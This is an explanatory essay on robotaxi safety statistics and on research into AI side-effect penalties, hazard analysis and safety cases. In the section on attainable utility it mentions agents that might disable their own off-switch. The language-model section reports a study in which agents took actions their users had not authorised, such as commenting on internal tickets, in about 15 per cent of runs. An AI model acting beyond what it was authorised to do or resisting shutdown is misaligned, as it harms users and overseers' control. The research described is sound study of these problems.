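Road deaths are common enough to be a major public health problem but extremely rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, worked out in *Driving to Safety* how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be

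$$e^{-Fn},\qquad F=1.09\times10^{-8}$$

For 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is safer, this chance has to be no more than 5 per cent. Solving for *n* gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{F}=\frac{3.00}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

At the time, driving that distance looked almost impossible, because a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years. In June 2026, Waymo said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, a rate that would cover the distance in about 16 months. But the required distance assumes no deaths, and it rises to 435 million miles if there is one.

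Finding a small change takes far more driving than finding a large one. If chance alone determines when crashes happen, a count that averages *N* typically varies by about √*N*. A change of a fraction δ adds or removes δ*N* events, and it stands out from chance only when δ*N* is about twice √*N*. The number of events needed is therefore roughly

$$N\approx\frac{4}{\delta^{2}}$$

The table uses RAND's death rate and, for injuries, the 3.77 crashes per million miles that Waymo uses as its human benchmark.

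| Change in harm | Events needed | Miles, counting deaths | Miles, counting injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 1.5 billion | 4 million |
| 10% | 400 | 37 billion | 106 million |
| 1% | 40,000 | 3.7 trillion | 10.6 billion |

People in the United States drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Even if conditions otherwise stayed the same, it would take more than a year of all that driving to have an even chance of detecting a 1 per cent rise in road deaths. Ripple effects are likely to be about this small because they are spread over everyone near the cars. A car's effect on its own crashes can be far larger, and so is much easier to measure.

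### What the crash comparisons establish

The newest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo with human drivers, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), including Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's safety data have since grown to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The later figures are not an independent check on the paper because they include the same miles and use the same method. The table compares the reductions Waymo reports from the paper with the later ones.

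| Injury crashes involving | 56.7 million miles | 271.3 million miles | Crashes, actual and expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | −92% | −93% | 7 and 93 |
| Cyclists | −82% | −86% | 9 and 65 |
| Motorcyclists | −82% | −82% | 8 and 43 |
| Vehicles at intersections | −96% | −96% | 15 and 404 |

Across all crash types, Waymo's cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82 per cent fewer that set off an airbag, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The last figure compares about three Waymo crashes with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo does not compare deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough.

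Researchers have to adjust human crash rates before comparing them with Waymo's. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo also weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't do the same for the time of day, because the mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages.

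Some of the differences between cities come from these benchmarks. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, but Waymo's own rate is only slightly lower in San Francisco. The benchmark there is 6.71 crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles.

Teoh and colleagues at the insurers' research institute, IIHS, whose figures on rear-end crashes appeared earlier, independently reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over the same 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, reportable crashes were only 35 per cent lower, and in Austin the rate was 4 per cent higher, although the sample there was small. The whole comparison used 64 driverless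 Waymo crashes, and the researchers had to read every report to decide which crashes qualified. They say this method will be unsustainable as the number of cars grows.

Researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. They can still compare what kinds of crashes the companies have, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, but such figures are easy to misread. Waymo's cars were in 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Yet these crashes make up 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes and only 17 per cent of the human benchmark, because other crashes fell even further. Someone who saw only the percentages might wrongly conclude that the cars cause more rear-end crashes.

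Together, the studies provide strong evidence that a Waymo car is involved in far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human-driven car on the same city streets. They provide little evidence about motorways, snow or other companies' cars, and they don't establish how many people are hurt in the city as a whole.

### Harm that never enters the crash record

Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Police records of human crashes do not list a driver who provoked a collision without being hit, so counting such cases only for Waymo would be unfair. But the rule also excludes many of the crashes that a ripple effect would produce. When a Waymo stopped on US 101 in October 2025, a driver swerved around it and hit a pickup truck. The comparison would leave out this crash because nothing touched the Waymo, and also because it happened on a motorway.

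Waymo says its figures account for the danger from cars that stop unexpectedly. The figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits the stopped car, but not delays to fire engines, as happened during the San Francisco power outage, or a collision two streets away caused by the queue behind the car. If an ambulance patient dies after a delay, the death is recorded in hospital records, if anywhere, with no mention of a robotaxi.

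Officials in Austin said that Waymo cars had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026, according to SFist's summary of the CNN investigation. Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be right, but it is the wrong measure if a few of the incidents are very serious. Lawmakers in Arizona proposed that companies also report near-misses, but the bill failed.

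Data on stopped cars exist, but the public cannot see most of them. Waymo has to report where and for how long its cars stop to the California Public Utilities Commission. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, writes that the company has marked several parts of these reports as confidential:

- where trips begin and end
- where cars stop away from the kerb
- how long stoppages last
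- where the cars charge

Hatlestad campaigns for a climate group that wants fewer cars of any kind, but the complaint about data does not depend on that aim. Keeping trip ends secret can protect riders, since a precise address may identify someone. It is less clear that keeping the length of a stoppage secret protects anyone's privacy. With the time, place and length of each stoppage, a city could check its records for ambulances that passed the same spot and see whether they arrived late.

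### When the compared groups share a road

A medical trial can compare treated and untreated patients because one person's pill does not normally affect anyone else. When one subject's treatment does affect others, statisticians call it interference. Comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers have this problem because the human drivers have to drive around the robotaxis.

Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and robotaxis have 1, a reduction of 75 per cent. If the robotaxis then start stopping in awkward places, and this raises the human rate to 4.2 while theirs stays at 1, the measured reduction grows to 76 per cent. The robotaxis appear safer than before only because they have made the streets more dangerous for other people. With today's small fleets, this error is probably tiny.

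Citywide counts can avoid this problem because they include everyone the cars might affect. Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) makes a rough comparison of this kind. It says that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose by 2.6 per cent between 2023 and 2025, after Waymo began operating there. But its counts, 2,896 and 2,907, give a rise of only 0.4 per cent, which is well within chance. The 2023 baseline is also doubtful, since IIHS dates Waymo's expansion to San Francisco to 2022. The article adds that pedestrian deaths in Phoenix rose from 80 in 2019 to 109 in 2023, but they also rose across the United States over those years.

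A better design subtracts the change in a similar city without robotaxis:

$$\text{effect}=(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}})$$

If injuries fall from 2,900 to 2,850 in city A and rise from 2,900 to 2,950 in city B, the estimated effect of the robotaxis is 100 fewer injuries. Comparing the cities removes the effect of anything that influences both equally, such as the weather or the price of fuel, but it does not remove chance. With four counts of about 2,900, chance typically shifts the estimate by about 108 injuries, so an effect has to exceed about 215 injuries, or 7 per cent, to be distinguished from chance. The cities also have to be far enough apart that neither affects the other, and similar enough that their injuries would have changed by the same amount without the robotaxis.

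Time-switching designs do not need a matching city. The operator changes the rule for the entire fleet at random intervals, such as every six hours, and researchers compare what happens across the city under each rule. All the cars follow the same rule at once, so the comparison includes jams and queues between them. Researchers can also measure something more frequent than injuries, such as ambulance journey times. If these typically vary by 3 minutes, about 2,600 calls under each rule would be enough to detect a difference of 10 seconds, assuming the calls are independent.

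If a test changes the rule every six hours, one period can affect the next. A backlog of waiting cars can last an hour after its cause has gone, so researchers would discard the first hour of each period. This does not help with effects that take months to appear. Pedestrians cannot learn that a car always stops if the rule keeps changing, so the test would miss the reaction that Millard-Ball predicts. Comparing cities over several years could capture that reaction, but only if the effect were large.

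### Are the measured gains large enough anyway?

Waymo's figures imply 841 fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles than human drivers would have had. To cancel that reduction, the cars would have to indirectly cause one extra injury crash elsewhere for about every 320,000 miles they drive. A human-driven car is in an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. It is hard to believe that robotaxis injure people indirectly almost as often as ordinary cars do directly, and no evidence suggests a rate close to that. Someone who wants fewer injuries could reasonably favour expanding the service now and studying its side effects along the way.

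Added traffic is a more serious objection, because it needs no unusual behaviour from the cars. If people take a robotaxi when they would have caught a bus or stayed at home, the city gets extra miles and extra crashes. Waymo answers that its cars prevent more than 80 per cent of crashes, so total driving would have to grow by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased. This does not follow. The answer depends on how many human-driven miles each robotaxi mile replaces. With 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, the break-even point is

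$$\frac{0.67}{3.77}\approx0.18$$

Every 100 robotaxi miles therefore have to replace at least 18 human-driven miles to avoid increasing crashes. Hatlestad writes that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California over 18 months were driven without a passenger. On that basis, about 36 per cent of the miles with passengers would have to replace human driving. That seems achievable, since many riders would otherwise have taken a taxi, but Streetsblog notes that Waymo offered no proof that it is getting people out of their own cars.

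The argument from large local gains is persuasive about ordinary days, but nobody can yet confirm it from a city's injury records. If robotaxis made up 1 per cent of traffic, ripple effects that raised everyone else's injury rate by 0.83 per cent would cancel the robotaxis' whole benefit. Detecting a rise that small would take about 58,000 injuries, or 20 years of San Francisco's records, even if nothing else about the city's traffic changed. The average injury rate per mile is also a poor guide to rare events in which many cars fail together. A fleet ten times as large could block many more streets in an earthquake than Waymo's cars did in the power outage, and no such case has occurred in the miles driven so far.

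## Changing the objective so that outside effects count

A planner can take a ripple effect into account before acting if its cost function includes an estimate of that effect, even when the effect is too small to find in a city's injury records. Researchers have tried penalising each decision for the harm it adds to others, penalising large changes to the surroundings, and including other agents' prospects in the planner's goal. These approaches differ mainly in how much the designer has to know about the people affected.

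### A charge equal to the added risk

In the two-road example, a driver who joins the second road ignores an added risk of *x* to the others there, where *x* is the share of drivers using it. If every driver on it pays a charge of *x*, risk plus charge comes to 2*x* on the second road and stays at 1 on the first. This sum is lower on the second road while fewer than half the drivers use it and higher once more than half do. Drivers who think only of themselves therefore end up split evenly between the roads, which gives a total risk of 0.75.

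The charge does not have to be exactly right. A fixed charge *c* between 0 and 1 leaves a share 1 − *c* of drivers on the second road, and the total risk becomes

$$R=0.75+(c-0.5)^2$$

The best fixed charge is 0.5. A charge of 0.3 gives a total of 0.79 and a charge of 0.8 gives 0.84, both well below the 1.00 with no charge.

Drivers gain nothing from the charge unless the road authority returns the money. With the right charge, risk and payment together come to 1 on either road, the same as before. Half the drivers each pay 0.5, so if the authority divides the revenue equally among all drivers, each gets back 0.25 and their total of risk and payment falls to 0.75.

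The same method covers the people who live beside the second road. Each car adds 0.4 to their risk, so the charge rises to *x* + 0.4. The figures for the two roads are then equal when 2*x* + 0.4 = 1, or *x* = 0.3, the share that gave the lowest total with residents included.

A navigation app that chooses the route can add the charge to the second road's score without anyone having to collect money. Suppose 40 per cent of drivers use such an app. The other 60 per cent choose selfishly and take the second road, the app sends its users down the first, and the total is 0.76, almost as good as the optimum. But the app's users each bear a risk of 1 while everyone else bears 0.6, so they have a good reason to switch to an app that leaves the charge out. If only 10 per cent keep it, the total rises to 0.91. A toll avoids this problem because drivers have to pay it whichever app they use.

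### Who sets the charge for people nobody can observe?

The residents' figure of 0.4 is invented, and every possible source of a real one has drawbacks. A navigation company knows how many cars it sends down a street but not who crosses it on foot, and it has a business interest in a low estimate. A city has injury records but cannot see most of the data on where robotaxis stop and for how long. A court could impose the charge afterwards as damages, but only for harm that someone has traced to its cause.

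One way round the missing information is to charge for something visible that usually accompanies the harm. For a car stopped in a lane, a city could use the length of the stop and the normal flow of traffic. If *f* cars a minute arrive, none can pass and each carries one person, a stop of *t* minutes costs the people behind

$$D=\frac{f\,t^2}{2}$$

minutes of waiting, before counting the time the queue takes to clear. With five cars a minute, a two-minute stop costs them 10 minutes and an 8.6-minute stop costs them 185. At the official value of $13.30 an hour, the charges would be about $2 and $41. A flat rate per minute would therefore charge too little for long stops, which are the ones that block other intersections.

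An average like this still misses the most serious cases. It could include a small amount for the chance that an ambulance is in the queue, but the operator would pay the same whether the stopped car was holding up an ambulance or a delivery van. The operator would have a reason to clear the ambulance's path first only if the charge depended on who was actually waiting, and the average was meant to make that information unnecessary.

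### When several machines cause one harm

A penalty for added harm can also fail when extra machines don't make the harm any worse. Suppose two robots stop in a corridor that either alone would block. Removing one would leave the corridor blocked, so neither counts as adding harm and neither is penalised. Two robotaxis stopped side by side across a street would escape the penalty in the same way. It can also be hard to tell which machines contributed when people can see only the joint result. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) listed how to identify the responsible agent precisely as an open question for systems with several machines.

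Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, proposed a way to divide the bill. A central monitor knows the penalty *R* for every combination of robots' states, either from its designers or from human feedback. For each robot *i*, it works out *R*<sub>*i*</sub>, the lowest penalty that this robot could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, robot *i* then pays

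$$B_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R,\qquad b_i=\frac{R_{\max}+R-R_i}{2}$$

where *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest penalty possible.

Suppose three robots cause a penalty of 10, which is also the maximum. Two of them could each have lowered it to 6, and the third could not have lowered it. The values of *b* are 7, 7 and 5, so their shares of the penalty are 3.7, 3.7 and 2.6. The third robot gets more than a quarter of the total, which seems unfair. But giving a share to robots that could not have lowered the penalty alone also solves the corridor problem, because the two robots there get 5 each and both have a reason to look for another way.

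Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulations of underwater robots that could damage coral, kitchen robots that had to keep food away from bins, and warehouse robots that could block corridors for human workers. In tests with up to 100 robots, the method consistently produced lower penalties than the alternatives when half the robots changed their plans. The calculation for 100 robots took about four minutes in the underwater world and nearly three and a half hours in the kitchen.

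They also ran two small wheeled robots around a room. The robots were in harmful states 40.3 per cent of the time when their objectives covered only their own tasks, 38.9 per cent when a version of the plain charge was applied to each robot's own contribution, and 10.3 per cent with the new division. This is one of the few tests in this field with physical machines, although it used only two robots on one map, not a fleet.

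The robots in these tests reduced side effects only where their tasks allowed. An operator that copied this rule would clear an ambulance's path only when doing so did not delay a passenger. The method also assumes that a robot working alone causes little or no harm, so it does not cover a single robotaxi stopping on a motorway.

### Penalising side effects in general

Charges work best for harms that have already been identified. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) asked how a system could avoid side effects its designers had not anticipated. An objective that covers only one part of the world gives the rest no value, so a system may cause a large disruption for a tiny gain. They suggested, among other approaches, learning a general penalty from many tasks, since side effects may be more similar across tasks than goals are. They also suggested penalising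 a system's control over its surroundings, but acknowledged that the available measure would not quite work because it reflects how precisely the system controls things more than how much it changes them.

Most later work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward works like a cost function with the sign reversed. The designer subtracts from it a penalty that grows with the distance between the present state of the world and some baseline state. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the balance between reward and penalty with a vase and an omelette. Walking round a vase takes only a little extra time, so a moderate penalty is enough to stop the agent from breaking it. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so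 its reward has to outweigh the penalty for breaking them.

An obvious penalty is one for making it impossible to return to the baseline. However, it reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability, which measures how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(\text{baseline};s)-R(\text{now};s),\,0\big)$$

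*S* is the set of all possible states. *R* is 1 for the state the agent is already in, falls with every step needed to reach a state, and is 0 if the agent can never reach it. The penalties were tested in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it stays for good. The simple penalty did not prevent this, because every way of moving the box was irreversible. Relative reachability led the agent to push the box sideways, which left more positions open.

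Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalised this from reaching states to pursuing goals. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue but has to remain able to pursue. Its reward for taking action *a* in state *s* becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

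*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*,*a*) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The fraction is the total change in the agent's abilities, relative to what they would be if it did nothing.

Suppose a trolley is blocking a hospital robot's way. The robot can push the trolley into a corner, where it could never pull it out again, or take a slightly slower route around it. The values in the table are invented, except for the λ of 0.67, which is Turner and colleagues' default.

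| Action | Could deliver the trolley | Could reach the lift | Could recharge | Task reward | Penalty fraction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shove the trolley | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1.0 | 11/20 | 0.63 |
| Go round | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0.8 | 2/20 | 0.73 |

The robot goes round, although nobody told it anything about trolleys in corners. With λ below about 0.44, it would shove the trolley instead.

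Moving closer to the lift adds to the penalty even though it is an improvement. Turner and colleagues count gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from disabling its own off-switch. Disabling it would make the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains may also lead the agent to avoid changes that people would welcome.

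In five gridworlds, an agent using this method and a perfect model of its surroundings achieved the best possible outcome every time. An ordinary learning agent did so in two of the five, and an agent using the original form of relative reachability did so in three. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough, which suggests that a change in an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to come with a similar change in its ability to pursue others. The results were more sensitive to the weight, λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and left it no chance to pursue the other goals.

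### Which baseline?

The formula compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Other baselines seem just as natural but can reward strange behaviour.

When a penalty for side effects uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent has a reason to stop the world from changing. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld sushi restaurant in which a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal just as fast without touching the dish. Under either the relative reachability or the attainable-utility penalty with this baseline, it took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would have been an irreversible change. A dispatch system with the same baseline might similarly treat ambulances leaving their stations as damage to prevent.

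Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted removes that problem but creates another. In the vase gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt falls off and breaks unless the agent rescues it. The agent earned its reward by lifting the vase off the belt, but under most versions of the penalty it then put the vase back. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase kept adding to the penalty, and letting it break returned the world to the baseline.

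The step-by-step comparison in the formula avoids both problems, because the agent is penalised for each change only once, when it makes it. But the comparison has to extend into the future. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the program must simulate the results of each choice far enough ahead to include the vase breaking.

A self-driving car in traffic has no harmless way to do nothing. If doing nothing means leaving the steering wheel and pedals alone, a car on a winding road will crash at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a car would receive no penalty for spilling coffee, since the baseline crash would spill it too. A penalty that also counts gains in options would be worse, because steering safely round the bend leaves the car with far more options than crashing and would count as a large side effect.

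If the designer defined doing nothing as coming to a stop, stopping would have a penalty of zero in every situation. The robotaxis that stood at dark signals during the San Francisco power outage would have received no penalty, and neither would the one that stopped on US 101. This baseline does not penalise the type of ripple effect that a cautious car is most likely to cause. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better default for driving; that default is also wrong when someone is standing in the road. They say such defaults are hard to define independently of the task.

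The penalty is also hard to compute. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with 10,000 states has 100 million pairs, and a city street has far more states than that. Attainable utility needs only one set of values per auxiliary goal. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Turner and other colleagues later got good results with a single auxiliary goal in SafeLife, a more complicated simulated world.

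### Counting other agents' prospects

Both penalties measure the agent's own abilities. A robotaxi with 43 cars queued behind it can still reach its destination, recharge and return to the depot, so neither penalty would register much change, even though the people in the queue have fewer options. Amodei and his co-authors had already described side effects as a stand-in for externalities, the harms that fall on others, and pointed out that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

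Alamdari and colleagues therefore put other agents' expected rewards into the objective. In the simplest version, the agent receives an extra reward when it finishes its task:

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here *s*′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world, and *V*(*s*′) is how well somebody could do starting from there. The agent doesn't need to know who comes next, only a range of possibilities *V* with probabilities *P*(*V*). The factor γ discounts later rewards. The weight α<sub>2</sub>, called a caring coefficient, determines how much others count, and a similar weight α<sub>1</sub> applies to the agent's own reward.

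For agents that act at the same time, the formula adds the others' rewards at every step. Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a gridworld workshop where two agents must each build a box. Both need the only key, so if one agent leaves with it, the other is stuck. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and α<sub>1</sub> is 1.

| Weight on the other agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
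|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key leaves the first agent worse off by 1 and the second better off by 90, so a weight of just 1/90, or 0.011, on the second agent's outcome is enough to change the first agent's behaviour. A very small weight therefore produces nearly all the benefit. If the weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which moves a delay of 8 from the second agent to the first and leaves the total unchanged.

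Too much weight on one person can make things worse. In another example from the same paper, a neighbour loses 20 whenever someone walks through her garden. With a weight of 1 on her loss, the agent takes a longer path round the garden. With a weight of 10, it builds a fence, losing 50 to prevent her loss of 20. The fence also causes a small ripple effect, because a third agent who would have taken the short cut now has to walk further too. Counting the queueing drivers' delay had a similarly bad effect on the car behind the cyclist.

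An objective of this kind also needs a lot of information. Alamdari and colleagues did not address how to realistically estimate other people's prospects, and they note that different people's gains and losses may not be on the same scale. Their sequential version can also make it better for an agent never to finish, because its effect on others counts toward the objective only at the end.

The other agents in these experiments also follow fixed habits. A later paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), makes the same assumption in its example of a robot cook in a student kitchen, which should clean up and leave some milk for the next person. The assumption may be reasonable in a kitchen, but it leaves out people who adapt to the machine's behaviour, such as a pedestrian who learns that a considerate car always stops.

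An adapted version of the considerate objective did not help in Rustagi and Saisubramanian's physical test. Their two robots spent 46.8 per cent of the time in harmful states with it, compared with 40.3 per cent when they ignored side effects. The researchers attribute this to the joint penalty being smaller with so few robots, which made each robot less cautious. Both results vary by about 5 percentage points between runs, so the objective may have made no real difference, but it clearly did much worse than the divided penalty, which reduced the figure to 10.3 per cent.

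### Tests with language-model agents

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models that use software tools, a richer setting than a grid of squares. Five smaller models score each possible action for qualities such as harm and honesty, instead of the program calculating the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Actions are penalised if their scores differ from those of a safe default. The program raises the weight of the penalty after a violation and lowers it after a harmless step, which addresses the problem of choosing λ in advance.

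In one text adventure game, the method reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with about the same game reward. This is a reduction of about 41 per cent, although Overman and Bayati call it halving. The game had no action for doing nothing, so they used the action with the fewest violations as the default. That works when somebody can count the violations of every option beforehand, which is rarely possible with ripple effects. They also say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes because it learns from violations as they occur.

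*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured side effects in ordinary office work but did not test a penalty for them. Eleven language models each did 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program checked the model's actions against the list. In 15.2 per cent of runs, the model did something that was not on the list, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. The rate ranged from 5.5 to 25.9 per cent between models, though they completed similar shares of their tasks. The rate was about twice as high when the item involved was part of a series or had related items in another program.

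The study also reports unauthorised actions in 12.8 per cent of successful runs. That figure is somewhat inflated, because 45 tasks were deliberately ambiguous and had no goal to meet, so every run on them counted as a success. On the 156 clear tasks, the rate was 4.1 per cent. The check records whether an action was permitted, regardless of harm, so a helpful comment on a ticket counts the same as a confidential email to the wrong person. Still, a test that checked only whether the task was done would have missed all of these actions.

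In a smaller test on 115 tasks, the researchers told three models to ask for confirmation before making changes. This cut unauthorised actions by 52 to 71 per cent but lowered the share of completed tasks by 13 to 17 percentage points. The researchers did not measure how much time people would spend answering these requests, a task that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff during the power outage.

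## Analysing, testing and monitoring the whole system

A penalty for outside harm helps only with harms that somebody has thought of or can measure. To find others, engineers can analyse the whole service before it opens, including its remote staff and the surrounding streets, and then expand the fleet only as fast as they learn how it performs. The rule "stop and ask for confirmation" is a good test for these methods because it left robotaxis blocking San Francisco's streets even though the cars did roughly what their designers intended.

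### Tracing one rule with STPA

Older hazard analysis methods mostly focus on failures. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines what happens if each part of a system fails. Fault tree analysis traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to cover accidents in which every part works. Analysts using STPA look for instructions, from a person or a program, that are unsafe in the circumstances, and for necessary instructions that are missing.

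Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses. For a robotaxi service, the main loss is death or injury to anyone, whether or not a car touches them. One hazard is a car coming too close to another road user, and another is a car blocking a route that others need. Analysts who counted only collisions as losses would miss the second hazard, and the rest of the analysis would not reveal it.

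They then draw the control structure, which shows who instructs whom and what information comes back. The car's software controls the steering and brakes. A remote agent answers the car's request and clears it to go. Managers decide how many agents work each shift and when to suspend the service. The city's emergency dispatchers can phone the company but cannot move a car.

Next, the analysts ask how each instruction could be unsafe. In STPA, they always consider the same four possibilities, shown here for the agent's "you may go".

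| Possibility | Result in this service |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give the instruction | The car stays in its lane until a crew retrieves it |
| The agent gives it in the wrong situation | The car pulls out in front of crossing traffic |
| The agent gives it too late | The queue behind the car has already reached the next intersection |
| It stops applying too soon, or applies for too long | The car acts on it after the traffic has changed |

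Finally, the analysts work out scenarios that could lead to each result. An answer could come too late because the phone network is down. Smith, the legal scholar who wrote about the San Francisco jams, suggests that the car's software might reject everything the agent recommends. Or all the agents may be busy, and the analysts then have to ask what could make so many cars request help at once. They would think of a power cut here only if the control structure shows many cars sharing one group of agents, because a queue can't form with one car and one agent.

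The analysts can turn the scenario into a requirement. If *N* cars ask at the same moment and *c* agents take *s* minutes per request, the last car gets its answer after about *Ns*/*c* minutes. To keep that below a limit of *T* minutes, the company needs

$$N\le\frac{cT}{s}$$

With 70 agents and the invented service time used earlier of two minutes per request, keeping every wait within five minutes means that no single event should be able to stop more than 175 cars. If all 829 Waymo cars that drove through the affected area during the outage had requested help at once, the last would have waited nearly 24 minutes.

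The company could meet the requirement by adding agents, keeping fewer cars in any area with a shared power supply, or letting cars proceed without confirmation when the queue is long. The last option brings back some of the collision risk that confirmation was meant to reduce, so the analysts would have to repeat the exercise with the new rule.

### Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss?

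The power cut is easy to find in an analysis written after it happened. The best evidence that analysts can foresee an accident comes from comparisons of methods in which they did not know about a past accident in the system they were studying. Leveson and John Thomas write in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that in some of these comparisons only STPA found the cause. They also write that STPA found everything the older methods did and more, but they are not neutral judges of it.

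Independent comparisons are less one-sided. Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took beginners longer. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same forward-collision system for cars and got similar results from both. Hazard counts are a poor way to compare methods, because one analyst can list as a single hazard what another lists as five. None of these systems was a fleet sharing a city's streets, so the evidence that STPA finds ripple effects is indirect.

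The analysis takes little work compared with the disruption its findings may cause. According to Leveson, two people spent about five months on an early application to the American missile defence system. They found so many ways the system could inadvertently launch a missile that deployment was delayed another six months.

People also foresaw the robotaxi problem without STPA. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warned that a large power cut affecting traffic signals, or an overloaded phone network, could make hundreds of cars fail at once. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that a supervising driver's attention may be the safeguard against several hazards, and that the driver may be overwhelmed when those hazards occur together. The same is true of remote agents.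 Getting a company to act on a warning before it has suffered any harm may therefore be harder than foreseeing the problem.

### Standards and safety cases

One way to make developers respond to such warnings is to require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case consists of claims, such as "we have identified all the hazards", and the evidence for each. An assessor can then challenge a weak claim or ask about a missing one.

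Three industry documents apply to this work for automated vehicles. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies like the one behind the Cruise crash. Under it, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, try to shrink the hazardous groups through analysis and testing, and keep monitoring after release. It includes STPA among its illustrated methods. The third edition of UL 4600, from 2023, requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists many topics for developers to consider, including risks to other road users. It does not set pass/fail criteria for safety. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems.

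All three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. None of them sets a limit on how much harm a fleet may cause to people who never come near its cars, so the developer and the assessor have to make that judgement. There is also little public evidence that using these documents helps developers find ripple effects in advance. Waymo described its approach to safety cases in 2023, more than two years before the outage.

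Menon and Alexander propose that a safety case should cover how a design distributes risk among people. British law requires developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, but several designs can meet that test while endangering different people. For example, more sensitive obstacle detection makes a car less likely to miss a pedestrian but more likely to brake for something that isn't there, which endangers the driver behind.

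Their method therefore describes each risk by who is exposed to it, what causes it, and how far away and how much later the harm occurs. They call that distance in space and time the "effective risk horizon". One of their examples is a traffic jam that delays an ambulance several streets away.

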